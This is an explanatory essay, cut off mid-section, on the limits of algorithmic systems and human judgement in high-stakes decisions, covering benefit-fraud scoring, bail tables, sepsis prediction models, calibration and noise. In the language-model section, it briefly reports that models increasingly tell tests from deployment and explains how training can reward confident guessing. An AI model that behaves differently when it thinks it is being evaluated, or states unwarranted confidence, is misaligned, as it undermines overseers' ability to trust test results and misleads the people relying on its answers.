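# The limits of algorithmic systems and of human judgement in high-stakes decisions

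## What it means for a computer system to make a decision

Algorithmic decision-making is the use of computer systems to make decisions about people, or to help officials and professionals make them. Courts, hospitals, lenders, employers and welfare offices all use it. An *algorithmic system* is any computer process that turns data about a case into a score, a recommendation or a decision, and a *high-stakes decision* is one that can seriously affect someone's life, liberty, health, income or standing. The *developer* builds the system, and the *deployer*, often a different organisation, puts it to use. People who study these systems disagree about how much to hand over to them, and some of that disagreement comes from a more basic question about what it would take for software to decide anything at all.

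In Britain, people who claim Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit, can ask for an advance to live on until their first payment arrives. The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) paid 1.4 million of these advances in 2024–25. DWP uses a machine-learning model to estimate the probability that a request is fraudulent, according to its public record of the software, *Universal Credit Advances Model*. High-risk requests go to an employee, who reviews the available information and approves or declines them. If the employee declines a request and signs the letter, who or what made the decision?

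The department says that its employees make the decision. *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?* (Trendall, 2026) quotes a spokesperson as saying that "real people always make the final call" and reports that staff turned down about 7,000 of the flagged requests over three years. The department's position has some merit, because employees never see the risk score and do not know that the model made the referral. The department also mixes in requests from a random control group, which makes it hard for employees to simply follow the model.

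But the model alone picked those 7,000 people out for scrutiny. DWP also mentions requests "approved automatically", apparently the ones that no fraud control caught, and those claimants got an answer with no person involved. There are therefore at least two decisions, whom to suspect and whom to refuse, and only the refusal is clearly the employee's. *We forced the DWP to explain its benefits fraud algorithm*, by the campaign group Foxglove, describes a different process for another of the department's risk scores, in which caseworkers review every case, in a random mix of high and low scores that they never see. Foxglove had hoped to challenge this score in court, but concluded that it did not influence the outcome.

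It matters who decided because flags can be wrong. Gilman (2026) describes in *Code and Consequences* how fraud-detection algorithms led government agencies around the world to wrongly accuse thousands of people, some of whom went bankrupt or lost their jobs.

### Kinds of system, and where deployers put them

The simplest kind of system is a fixed rule that someone wrote beforehand, such as one that an advance cannot exceed the claimant's first estimated payment. A statistical score adds up weighted facts. *Who decides?* (McKay, 2025) reproduces the table that Kentucky used from 2011 to 2013 to score people awaiting trial. Judges saw only the risk band that the score fell into. A new charge while another case was pending added 7 points, a serious felony charge 1, earlier misdemeanour convictions 2, a history of drug or alcohol abuse 2, and no verified means of support 1. Someone with all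 of these would score 13, the top of the "moderate risk" band. One earlier felony conviction would raise the score to 14, and the judge would see "high risk" instead.

In a machine-learning classifier, a training procedure rather than a person sets the weights, adjusting them until the output fits the recorded outcomes of past cases. The finished classifier then sorts new cases into categories, as the DWP model does. A large language model, the kind of system behind today's chatbots, learns from enormous quantities of text to produce more text. A caseworker can give it a whole file in ordinary words and get back a recommendation with reasons. The worry applies to older kinds of system too. The UK's data-protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), points out in *What is ADM* that automated decision-making need not involve artificial intelligence or anything complex.

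How much a system decides depends at least as much on how the deployer uses it as on the type of software. The system may advise a person who makes the decision, make a decision that stands unless a person objects, or decide alone. An *override* is a person's decision to depart from the system's recommendation. *Human oversight* is any arrangement that gives people the job of checking, correcting or stopping a system. *Rethinking the Loop* (Center for Democracy & Technology and Benefits Tech Advocacy Hub, 2025) adds that people with this job should have "actual power to intercede".

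A system gives stronger advice when it adds a recommendation to its prediction. The economist Alex Albright, whose research McKay describes, studied this difference using a natural experiment in Kentucky. In the spring of 2011, 90 percent of cases scored low or moderate, yet judges released the defendants without money bail in only 32 percent of these cases. In June the legislature passed a law recommending no money bail for both groups. Albright compared defendants who scored just below and just above the law's cutoff, which fell between 13 and 14 points. Although the scoring stayed the same, lenient decisions rose by 50 percent just below the cutoff and did not change just above it, where the law recommended nothing. Albright argues that judges who followed the recommendation could share the blame for a bad outcome with the legislature. That is plausible, but the comparison is much better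 evidence that the recommendation influenced judges than of why it did.

A system's advice can also amount to a decision. A woman in Germany was refused a loan after SCHUFA, a credit agency, gave the lender negative information about her. SCHUFA refused to disclose how it weighed its data and maintained that its business partners made the actual decisions. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union rejected that argument, holding that calculating a credit score is itself a decision when it plays a determining role in whether a bank lends. On the facts before the court, too low a score led to refusal "in almost all cases". The judges were concerned that if only the bank's action counted as a decision, the agency would owe the applicant no account of its method, and the bank could not give one because it generally does not know the method.

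Under Britain's *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it, and people then have rights to information, to make representations, to obtain human intervention and to contest the outcome. For the intelligence services, the Act counts a process as entirely automated only if it includes no opportunity for a human being to accept, reject or influence the decision. This difference matters for systems that decide unless a person objects. An unused veto is still an opportunity to reject the decision, but it is hard to see how it could be meaningful involvement.

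Deployers may not know whether their decisions are solely automated. The ICO spoke with 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026. Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision making mean for AI* reports that the ICO concluded many of those with automated recruitment were probably relying on solely automated decisions without realising it.

### Moor on deciding

In *Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?*, the philosopher James Moor (1979) distinguishes a narrow sense of deciding from a broad one. In the narrow sense, to decide is just to select a course of action, as when someone picks a card for a magician. In the broad sense, deciding also includes finding out what the options are and weighing them.

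Moor argues that computers can decide in the broad sense, and not only in the narrow sense in which a coin can "decide" too. His example is a checkers program by the computer scientist A. L. Samuel. The program looked a few moves ahead and scored each resulting position with a polynomial, a weighted sum whose terms stood for configurations of pieces. It adjusted the weights and tried new terms by playing many games, some against itself. It played badly at first and eventually beat a champion. Moor calls this a paradigm of decision-making, and for checkers it is hard to disagree. The Kentucky table fits the broad sense much less well, because it weighs the twelve answers someone feeds it but investigates nothing beyond them.

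Moor thinks a decision need not be conscious. He points out that people choose their clothes without knowing why, and drive through heavy traffic while thinking about something else. These examples show that people can make a decision without being aware of it. They are weaker support for the idea that something with no awareness at all can decide, because the people in them are still conscious. The checkers program supports that idea better.

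In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), the Federal Court of Australia had to rule on whether a letter produced from a computer template conveyed a decision. Joseph Pintarich owed the Australian tax office about A$1.16 million, including roughly A$335,000 in interest, and asked the office to waive the interest. An officer keyed some details into the template and sent the resulting letter without reading it. In it the office agreed to accept A$839,115.43, "inclusive of" interest. Pintarich borrowed the money and paid, but the office later sought most of the remaining interest. Two of the three judges found for the tax office. They held that a decision to waive the interest needed a "mental process of reaching a conclusion", and that the officer had not reached one. Justice Kerr dissented, arguing that the legal idea of a decision must account for the fact that decisions can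 now occur "independently of human mental input".

Moor would presumably agree with Kerr on the general point. The case is awkward for both of them, though, because a letter template does not weigh options. No human or machine had decided, in the broad sense, to waive the interest Pintarich owed, yet the majority and Kerr both read the letter he received as an offer to do so.

Moor also distinguishes the *ability* to decide from the *power* to decide. Many people may be able to make presidential decisions, but only the president has the authority to. The distinction also applies to computers. Section 2 of the *Social Security Act 1998* allows benefits decisions in Britain to be made by an officer or by "a computer for whose operation such an officer is responsible". This gives the computer the power to decide, but it does not show that the computer can decide well.

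### What a system lacks

*Sentience* is the capacity to have experiences that feel good or bad, such as pleasure and pain. It is easy to confuse with intelligence, understanding and accountability. Intelligence is skill at solving problems and reaching goals, and Samuel's program had a little of it but showed no sign of being bothered when it lost. Understanding is harder to define, but it roughly means grasping what symbols stand for, such as knowing that "no verified means of support" may describe somebody with nothing to eat. Accountability means having to answer to other people for a decision and take the consequences. A newborn baby is sentient but isn't accountable for anything, and courts regularly hold companies accountable even though companies have no feelings.

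The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* shows why it matters to keep these apart. Using categories from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, it separates causal responsibility, which a computer can plainly have, from the capacity to understand what norms require, reason about it and act accordingly. Philosophers who deny that computers can be morally responsible give different reasons. Friedman and Kahn's objection concerns understanding: they argue that computers lack intentionality, the property of thoughts that makes them about something. Snapper accepts that computers can choose deliberately but holds that they cannot regret a choice, an objection closer to sentience. Daniel Dennett, by contrast, thinks that a machine with knowledge of the world and beliefs about beliefs might be morally responsible.

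Moor argues that the computers he has in mind are causally responsible for their decisions but not legally or morally responsible ("One cannot sue a computer"), so people have a continuing duty to ask whether a computer should be deciding.

### How anyone could tell whether it decides well

Moor treats competence as an empirical matter, and the evidence for it depends on the kind of decision. Under *clear standards*, each decision or series of decisions turns out right or wrong, so a bettor who keeps picking winning horses can show competence without a theory of why they win. Under *fuzzy standards*, there is no such record. Nobody can count a professor's "correct" grades, so one has to judge the professor's competence by the reasons given for each grade. Most high-stakes decisions probably lie somewhere between the two.

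Moor's example of a computer working under fuzzy standards is MYCIN, a program that recommended drugs for bacterial infections. Experts found its recommendations acceptable in 75 percent of cases, though they sometimes disagreed with one another. MYCIN had over 200 rules and could show a doctor how it had reached its conclusions. A large language model also gives reasons, and more fluently, but it generates them the same way as any other text. They may not describe what produced the recommendation, so justification is a weaker test than it was in 1979.

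Moor asks what kind of competence a computer decision-maker has and how anyone has demonstrated it. He imagines a company announcing that a computer has decided on a 20 percent layoff. The computer only found the 20 percent of employees with the least seniority, which took no more than competence at sorting a list. Moor also asks why, given people's goals and values, a computer is the better choice, and he would never let one set those basic goals. But he rejects both Joseph Weizenbaum's view that a computer's grounds for judging people must always be unacceptable and the maxim that people must always be able to override a computer.

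The same two questions apply to DWP's model, which is said to be good at spotting risky requests. The department's evidence is that it spots them about three times as well as random selection does. DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), the fairness assessment that accompanies the model, counts a referral as correct when an employee goes on to deny payment, whether or not the claimant lied on the form. The employee's verdict is a *proxy*, a measurable quantity that stands in for what the deployer cares about, here actual fraud. DWP does not show employees the score, which makes the comparison with random selection fair but cannot correct mistakes that employees make with flagged and unflagged claimants alike.

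Even on this measure, DWP found that the model referred non-UK nationals and some age groups more often than the later refusals could justify, and it undertook to retrain the model. The IMA, a watchdog for the rights of EU citizens in Britain, also looked into the nationality question. *DWP's fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (IMA, 2026) records that the watchdog closed the matter after DWP showed it that nationality is not a risk factor in the model. Some of the information was classified, so the public cannot check the demonstration. Leaving nationality out of a model also does not guarantee equal referral rates, because other facts about a claim may be correlated with nationality.

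### The argument in outline

Moor's questions are about the computer. The same two apply to the employee who reviews its referrals, and asking them of both leads to an argument about what deployers need to know:

1. Algorithmic systems make mistakes in high-stakes decisions.
2. So do the people who make, check or review those decisions.
3. Systems and people go wrong in different ways, and neither reliably catches the other's errors.
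4. Confidence, whether a system reports it or a person feels it, is a poor guide to accuracy.
5. Therefore a deployer must know the limits of the system and of the people around it.

The third premise could easily support the opposite conclusion, because a system and a person with different blind spots should together catch more errors than either would alone. To get that benefit, somebody has to know which of them to believe in a given case, so the fourth premise also matters. *Calibration* is the match between stated confidence and how often the answer is right. Where it is poor, neither a system's score of 95 percent nor an employee's feeling of certainty is enough to settle a disagreement between them.

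Someone who favours more automation could accept all of this and still reply that the system errs so much less often than a person that adding one makes decisions worse. Evidence about error rates can help test that claim. Someone who would reserve certain decisions for people objects instead that the argument treats accuracy as all that matters in a decision about a person.

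## How a system turns a case into a decision, and where errors enter

Algorithmic systems make mistakes in high-stakes decisions, and a deployer needs to know where an error came from because a badly chosen goal needs a different remedy from out-of-date records. The steps are the same for most systems that score people. Someone chooses a target, meaning what the system should find out, and then a proxy for it. Someone gathers past cases, fits a model to them and sets a threshold, and the deployer acts on the scores that cross it. Every step involves a human choice, and each choice can introduce a different kind of error.

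Two American medical systems show this unusually well, because outside researchers obtained the data needed to check them. One selects patients for extra care, and the other warns hospital staff about sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection.

### The target and its proxy

Many American health systems run programmes that give patients with complicated illnesses dedicated nurses and extra appointments. Places are expensive, so they should go to the patients who would benefit most. The target is therefore each patient's benefit, which no record contains because it depends on how the patient would do both with the programme and without it. Health systems instead assume that the sickest patients would benefit most. This assumption could be wrong, since some patients may be too ill for an extra nurse to make much difference, and even a perfect prediction of sickness would not reveal the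 mistake.

*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a widely used commercial algorithm that predicted each patient's medical costs over the coming year. Sickness is not a single number, so the algorithm used cost as a proxy. Cost is convenient because insurers record it for everyone and sick people tend to cost more.

The data covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital. The algorithm did not use race, and it looked fair when judged by cost, which it predicted about equally well for both groups. In the top 5 percent of scores, Black patients went on to cost $35,541 on average and White patients $34,059. But at the 97th percentile, where the hospital automatically put patients forward for the programme, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and White patients had 3.8. Measures of blood pressure,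 diabetes and kidney failure also showed that Black patients were sicker.

Care for Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than care for White patients with the same number of conditions. The paper suggests possible reasons, including trouble getting to a clinic, distrust of the health system and the way doctors perceive Black patients, but does not settle how much each contributes. Whatever the reasons, the gap meant that even an accurate prediction of cost would understate how ill Black patients were.

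To estimate the effect, the researchers simulated replacing healthier White patients above the cutoff with sicker Black patients below it, until those at the margin were equally sick. The Black share of the automatically selected group rose from 17.7 to 46.5 percent. Because the number of conditions used to measure need is itself a proxy, the direction of the change is more certain than its size.

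In another experiment, more useful to anyone building such a system, they trained three new models in the same way and changed only what the models predicted. Black patients made up 14.1 percent of the highest-risk group when the model predicted total cost, and 26.7 percent when it predicted how many chronic conditions would flare up. The switch did not reduce accuracy much. The cost model's top 3 percent of patients accounted for 16.5 percent of all spending, compared with 12.1 percent for the chronic-conditions model's top 3 percent.

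Doctors had a chance to correct the algorithm. The hospital referred everyone whose score was above the 55th percentile to their own doctor, who saw further information about them and considered whether to enrol them in the programme. Of the patients enrolled, 19.2 percent were Black, compared with 18.3 percent expected from a random draw of patients with similar scores. Obermeyer and colleagues say the doctors corrected a small part of the bias, but by the paper's own test the difference could easily be due to chance. If the programme had enrolled the patients with the most predicted illness at each score, 26.9 percent would have been Black.

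Errors in sepsis prediction start with the definition of sepsis. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) tested one model on 198,494 hospital visits. The definition researchers prefer yielded 5,832 cases of sepsis, while the one used for official reporting on hospital quality yielded 2,366, so the number of cases the model misses depends on which definition is used. Even the researchers' definition may be a poor guide to when patients need help. For *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment*, 153 clinicians read accounts drawn from eight real cases. On average, they would have started antibiotics 7.0 hours before the onset time set by that definition. A model that predicted this onset time exactly could still identify patients hours after clinicians would have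 treated them.

### Past cases, and facts that nobody recorded

The most widely studied sepsis model comes from Epic Systems, whose software holds patient records for a large share of American hospitals. Epic developed the first version on data from three health organisations and released it in 2018. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, the physician Karandeep Singh explains that the developers identified cases from billing codes and dated the onset of sepsis to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. Clinicians miss some cases, and a model trained on their actions tends to learn to miss them too. DWP's fraud model has the same weakness, because its measure of success is whether an employee refused the payment.

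Past cases can also lack outcomes. A lender never finds out whether the applicants it turned away would have repaid, which complicates comparisons between algorithms and people.

A system also misses facts about a person that nobody recorded. A fitted model computes a score from recorded facts, so two people with identical entries get identical scores, however different they are in other ways. Under Kentucky's bail table, someone due to start a job on Monday and someone with no job prospects could both get the point for "no verified means of support". A judge who hears about the job can take it into account, but the table has no entry for it. *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans* (Solove and Matsumi, 2024) argues that data about people tends to capture "the brute facts of what we do without the reasons".

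A developer can add more variables, and a language model can read free-text notes that older systems ignored. This helps only with what somebody recorded, and sometimes surprisingly little. The blog Conversable Economist, summarising work by the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, describes a competition in which 160 teams received detailed records on thousands of families, starting from a child's birth, and tried to predict outcomes when the child was 15. None of the teams did well. For single events, such as whether the main caregiver had lost a job, the predictions were only slightly better than random, and the entries were "much better at predicting each other than at predicting the truth". The decisive facts may have been missing from the data, or such events may depend largely on luck, and in either case a better model would probably not have helped much.

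### Fitting the model, and using it somewhere new

The developer chooses what kind of model to fit to the past cases and which facts to give it. The fitted model will use any pattern in those facts that brings its scores closer to the recorded outcomes, including useless patterns. One input to the first version of Epic's sepsis model was whether a patient was receiving antibiotics. Patients on antibiotics are more likely to have sepsis, but often they are on them because a doctor already suspects it.

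Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, measured how much this inflated the model's apparent accuracy. They used a standard statistic called the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen patient with the condition gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. A perfect model has an AUROC of 1, and random guessing has an AUROC of 0.5. Across 77,582 hospital stays, Epic's model had an AUROC of 0.87 when the researchers counted every score up to discharge, and 0.62 when they counted only scores from before a patient met the criteria for sepsis. When they used only scores from before staff had ordered any relevant test or treatment, which is when a warning is most useful, the AUROC was 0.47, slightly worse than random guessing. Earlier scores were also based on less information, which may account for some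 of the drop.

Epic had reported an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.83 for its sepsis model. Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, found an AUROC of 0.63 at the University of Michigan's hospitals. The model missed 67 percent of the 2,552 cases of sepsis while raising alerts in 18 percent of all hospital stays. Staff had already promptly treated all but 183 of the patients it caught.

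Part of the gap was probably due to *distribution shift*, a difference between the cases a system was built on and those it is now used on. But the two sides also defined sepsis and its onset differently, according to Singh, who worked on the study and accepts that Epic's analysis was not wrong. Studies that apply one model to different patients give better evidence of shift. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) includes one study of nine hospitals, where the AUROC ranged from 0.54 to 0.72. The model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer and more patients with several illnesses, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*.

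A hospital's mix of patients can also change. Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, compared the third week before each health system's first COVID-19 case with the third week after it. The number of patients fell by 35 percent, yet daily alerts rose by 43 percent. The University of Michigan switched its alerts off after nurses complained. The researchers did not measure the alerts' accuracy. Hospitals had cancelled routine operations, so the remaining patients were sicker and some of the extra alerts may have been right, but staff still had to deal with all of them.

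Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022, which hospitals can refit to their own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues ran both versions on 227,091 visits at four health systems in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2026). The AUROC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84 for the old version and from 0.82 to 0.92 for the new one, and it improved at every site. The new version also performed much better than the old one when they counted only scores from before clinicians had apparently recognised the sepsis. All four health systems had refitted the new version beforehand, so we can't tell from this study how much of the gain came from local data and how much from a better design.

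Patel and colleagues found an average AUROC of 0.65 across outside evaluations. Epic replied that those studies mostly covered its older models, according to TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance*. That is a fair defence of the current product, but it does little for patients at the more than 100 organisations that, by Epic's count, were still using the original model in August 2025.

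### Thresholds and rare events

A score leads to a decision only when someone sets the threshold for acting on it. Lowering the threshold catches more true cases but raises more false alarms, and statistics alone cannot determine how many false alarms are worth accepting to avoid one missed case. Jercich reports in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* that, after the 2021 study, Epic objected that the researchers had chosen a low threshold and that a higher one would reduce false positives. A higher threshold would have done so, but it could not have caught any of the cases that the lower one missed. The hospital's threshold of 6 was also within Epic's recommended range of 5 to 8.

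The rarity of what a system is meant to detect matters as much as the threshold. Suppose a welfare office receives 100,000 claims, of which 1 percent, or 1,000, are fraudulent. Its system catches 90 percent of the fraudulent claims and wrongly flags 5 percent of the honest ones. It therefore flags 900 fraudulent claims and 4,950 of the 99,000 honest ones, so only about 15 percent of its 5,850 flags are correct.

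If *p* is the share of claims that are fraudulent, *s* the share of frauds that the system catches and *f* the share of honest claims that it wrongly flags, then:

share of flags that are right = *ps* / (*ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

If 5 percent of claims were fraudulent instead of 1 percent, about 49 percent of the same system's flags would be correct. Someone who knows only that a system "catches 90 percent of fraud" therefore knows very little about how likely a flagged claim is to be fraudulent.

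At each of the four health systems that tested the second version of Epic's sepsis model, Wong, Currey and colleagues set the threshold so that the model would catch 60 percent of sepsis cases.

| Health system | Visits with sepsis | Other visits wrongly flagged | Flags that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 4.1% | 17% | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 6.4% | 12% | 26% |
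| Emory | 3.5% | 6% | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 1.8% | 4% | 20% |

MetroHealth's model wrongly flagged a much smaller share of patients than Oregon's, but its flags were less likely to be right because sepsis was much rarer there. The threshold that caught 60 percent of cases ranged from a score of 14 in Michigan to 37 at Emory, so a hospital that copied another's threshold could get very different results.

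### Acting on the score

Finding fraud in 15 percent of flagged claims is fifteen times better than picking claims at random. Whether that is good enough depends on what the deployer does with a flag, because that determines how much harm the same errors cause. If a flag leads to a short phone call, 4,950 honest people lose a few minutes each. If it stops their payments until someone has time to investigate, some of them may miss a rent payment.

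A well-chosen action can also make an imperfect score useful. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, a systematic review, describes a randomised study of 598 emergency patients with sepsis. A warning in the patient's record and an automatic message to a pharmacist cut the median wait for antibiotics from 3.0 hours to 2.3.

At this last step, a fixed model that gets some feature of a case wrong also gets it wrong in every similar case, so the errors do not cancel out however many cases it handles. A hundred caseworkers would probably not all share the same misunderstanding, so a claimant unlucky with one might do better with another. Obermeyer and colleagues cite industry estimates that health systems apply tools like the one in their study to about 200 million Americans a year. If many of those tools use cost as a proxy for need, the same patients may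 lose out wherever they go. But a developer who finds such an error can correct it everywhere at once, as the experiment with different proxies suggests, which is faster than retraining a country's doctors.

### How a language model produces an answer

A language model works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it calculates a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one, usually one of the most likely, adds it to the text and runs the calculation again. To build the model, developers first adjust its weights until it predicts the next token well across a very large body of text. They then train it further to produce answers that people rate highly or that a program can verify. Many recent models also write out intermediate steps before answering. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the second *International AI Safety Report*,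 credit this technique with particularly large gains in mathematics, software engineering and science.

When a caseworker asks a language model whether to refuse a claim, the earlier choices still affect the answer but are harder to find. The caseworker has not specified how many wrongful refusals are acceptable for each fraud caught, so that trade-off comes from the model's training and the wording of the question.

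A language model's fluent wording is weak evidence that its answer is right, because the same calculation produces the prose whether or not the facts are available to it. Nearly every document in the training data gives the model practice at writing good sentences, but the date on which a particular tenancy ended may appear in neither the training data nor the claimant's file. The model can still assign a high probability to a specific, plausible date, which will read as smoothly as the correct one. Clear wording is better evidence when it comes from a person, because people usually have to learn about something before they can explain it clearly.

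Success on hard problems doesn't reliably show that a model will succeed on easier ones either. Bengio and colleagues describe the abilities of leading models as "jagged". In early 2026, the models could answer expert-level science questions but had trouble counting objects in a picture. Models have improved a great deal since, and any list of their failures quickly goes out of date. The unevenness is still a problem for deployers, because a model may fail on cases that a person finds easy.

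Training can even encourage a model to guess when it doesn't know the answer. Suppose a test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10 percent chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, while "I don't know" earns zero, so training on that test rewards guessing. If a wrong answer lost three points, answering would score better on average than "I don't know" only when the chance of being right was above 75 percent. Developers can therefore make a model's confidence more accurate by penalising wrong answers in training, but the model will then decline more questions.

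### Measuring confidence

If a system is well calibrated, about 80 percent of the answers it gives with 80 percent confidence are correct. The usual measure of miscalibration is the *expected calibration error*. To compute it, a tester sorts the answers into bands by confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each band, and averages the gaps, weighting each by its band's share of the answers.

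Suppose that a model answers 100 questions about benefit claims:

| Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Accuracy | Gap | Weighted gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 50 | 40 | 80% | 15 points | 7.5 |
| 75% | 30 | 21 | 70% | 5 points | 1.5 |
| 55% | 20 | 12 | 60% | 5 points | 1.0 |

The expected calibration error is 10 percentage points, or 0.10. Most of it comes from the top band, which is also the most dangerous because a deployer who passes only uncertain cases to a person would accept those 50 answers without review, including the 10 that are wrong.

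A model can have a low calibration error and still not be useful. This one was right 73 times out of 100, so if it had given the same answers with 73 percent confidence in each, its calibration error would have been zero. But with the same confidence in every answer, users couldn't tell which ones to check.

Calibration error can be misleading when the event is rare, as it is with sepsis. The 2021 study found the first version of Epic's model poorly calibrated. For the second version, Dutta and colleagues report a calibration error of 0.05 under the researchers' definition of sepsis and 0.07 under the one used for hospital quality. These figures may well be an improvement, but a model that gave every patient a risk of zero would have had smaller errors, 0.029 and 0.012, because only 2.9 percent of visits involved sepsis under the first definition and 1.2 percent under the second. The model's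 scores also run from 0 to 100, like percentages, but a score of 60 does not mean a 60 percent risk.

When a language model states "I am 95 percent sure," that statement is also generated text. Testing is needed to find out whether the stated confidence matches how often the model is right, and test results may not carry over to real use. Bengio and colleagues report that it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from deployment.

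Greater accuracy can also make a model seem better at identifying its own errors. If a model always reports 95 percent confidence and its accuracy rises from 70 to 90 percent, its calibration error falls from 25 points to 5, a real gain for anyone relying on it. But it still reports the same confidence for wrong answers as for right ones, and because mistakes are rarer, a person checking its work has less reason to expect one.

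## How human judgement errs, and how it compares with algorithms

People who check a system's work make mistakes of their own. In the book *Noise* (2021), the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and his co-authors Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein split human error into two components. *Bias*, in the statistical sense they use, is the average error over a set of judgements, so a court whose sentences come out a year too long on average has a bias of one year. *Noise* is unwanted variation between judgements of the same case, as when one judge would give an offender three years and a colleague down the corridor would give seven. The two combine in a simple way:

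mean squared error = bias² + noise²

Noise here is the standard deviation of the judgements, which measures how far they typically fall from their own average. The identity holds because each judge's error is the group's bias plus that judge's distance from the group's average. Squaring this sum gives both squares plus a cross term, which averages to zero because the distances above the average cancel the distances below it.

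Suppose the right sentence is 5 years, and three judges give 3, 5 and 7. Their errors are −2, 0 and 2, which average zero, so as a group they have no bias. The squared errors are 4, 0 and 4, with a mean of about 2.67. A rule that gives everyone 6 years is always 1 year too high, but its mean squared error is only 1.

The rule beats these judges as long as its bias is below 1.63 years, the square root of 2.67. If it gave everyone 7 years, its squared error would be 4, which is worse than the judges' 2.67. The result also depends on squaring the errors, which makes one sentence that is two years off as bad as four that are one year off. Someone who cared only about how often the sentence was exactly right would prefer the judges, since one of the three got it right. A court could also reduce noise by averaging several judges' sentences. If three judges drawn at random from a large bench with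 this spread decided independently, averaging their sentences would cut noise² to a third, about 0.89, which is slightly better than the rule but requires three judges.

An overall average can hide prejudice. If judges give one group of offenders sentences that are a year too long and an equally large group sentences that are a year too short, their average bias is zero, and the unfairness appears in the formula only as extra variation.

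Unlike bias, noise can be measured without knowing the right answer, by giving several professionals the same case and comparing their judgements. strategy+business' *How noisy is your company* reports the results when two of the three people who wrote the book *Noise* did this at an insurance company. The median difference was 55 percent between underwriters pricing identical policies and 43 percent between claims adjusters valuing identical claims. If the difference is a share of the average quote, 55 percent could mean that one underwriter asks for $7,250 and another for $12,750. The three authors also asked 828 senior executives in various industries how much variation they expected between experts, and the median answer was 10 percent. One company's figures don't show how noisy other professions are, but courts may not be much better. Next Big Idea Club's *Noise*, a summary of the book,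 cites a study in which the average sentence was seven years and two randomly chosen judges differed by 3.5 years.

Sunstein (2022), in *Governing by Algorithm?*, argues for algorithms in government agencies because a fixed rule avoids noise, the variation in how people judge the same case. He adds that algorithms may be less biased than officials because they rely on statistical predictors instead of mental shortcuts, though he accepts that they can perpetuate discrimination. *The Misuse of Algorithms in Society* (2023) objects that algorithms can be noisy too. If two clerks would record the same interview differently, the claimant's score depends on the clerk. Some systems also give different outputs for the same input. Posner and Saran (2026), in *Silicon Formalism*, describe a test in which Blair-Stanek and Van Durme asked language models which side should win various legal disputes.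 Even with the randomness setting at zero, some models gave unstable answers to as many as half of the questions. The test used GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Gemini 1.5, all long superseded, so the rate is probably out of date, but being software does not guarantee that a language model is free of noise.

### The case for rules

Researchers were comparing experts with formulas long before machine learning. In *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about twenty studies that compared the two on questions such as how someone would do in training or whether a prisoner would reoffend. The formula did at least as well as the expert in nearly all the studies.

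The comparison is only between ways of combining information. In *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, Grove and Meehl define the clinical method as informal contemplation, sometimes with discussion among colleagues, and the mechanical method as a formal procedure such as an equation. An interviewer's rating can be one of the equation's inputs, so Meehl's case for rules leaves room for human impressions, provided that someone records them as numbers and the formula weighs them.

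Robyn Dawes's *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979) examines how good a prediction formula needs to be. In one of its examples, people predicted graduate students' grades from ten facts about each student. Their predictions had an average correlation of 0.33 with the real grades, where 1 would be perfect and 0 useless. Linear models fitted to imitate each person's predictions, without using the real grades, reached 0.50. The most likely explanation is noise, meaning that people weighed the facts inconsistently, while the models applied each person's usual weights every time. Adding up the ten facts with equal weights did better still, at 0.60.

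Equal weights work only if someone has already picked relevant facts and knows whether each one raises or lowers the prediction, and people seem to be good at both. Extra complexity may add little accuracy. According to *Psychological AI*, COMPAS, a commercial risk score that American courts have consulted for more than a million defendants, uses over 130 variables but predicts no more accurately than poorly paid online workers with little or no experience of the task.

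The largest of the older reviews, *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000), covered 136 studies of human health and behaviour. It found that formulas were about 10 percent more accurate than experts on average. By Grove and Meehl's count, the formula was clearly more accurate in 64 studies, the expert was clearly more accurate in 8, and the two were about equally accurate in the other 64. Under other methods of analysis, the formula was clearly more accurate in fewer studies, as few as a third in Grove and colleagues' figures.

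In this literature, formulas rarely do worse than experts, but they don't beat them as consistently as people often claim when citing it. Where the two perform equally well, a deployer might still reasonably choose the formula because it is cheap and consistent. But a deployer who expects much greater accuracy from replacing experienced staff has about even odds of being disappointed, even if the local problem resembles the ones in the review.

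### When outcomes are visible for only some people

Comparing human judgement with algorithms requires a record of the outcome in every case, but high-stakes decisions often make a complete record impossible. If a judge detains a defendant, nobody finds out whether the defendant would have come back to court. Statisticians call this the *selective labels problem*.

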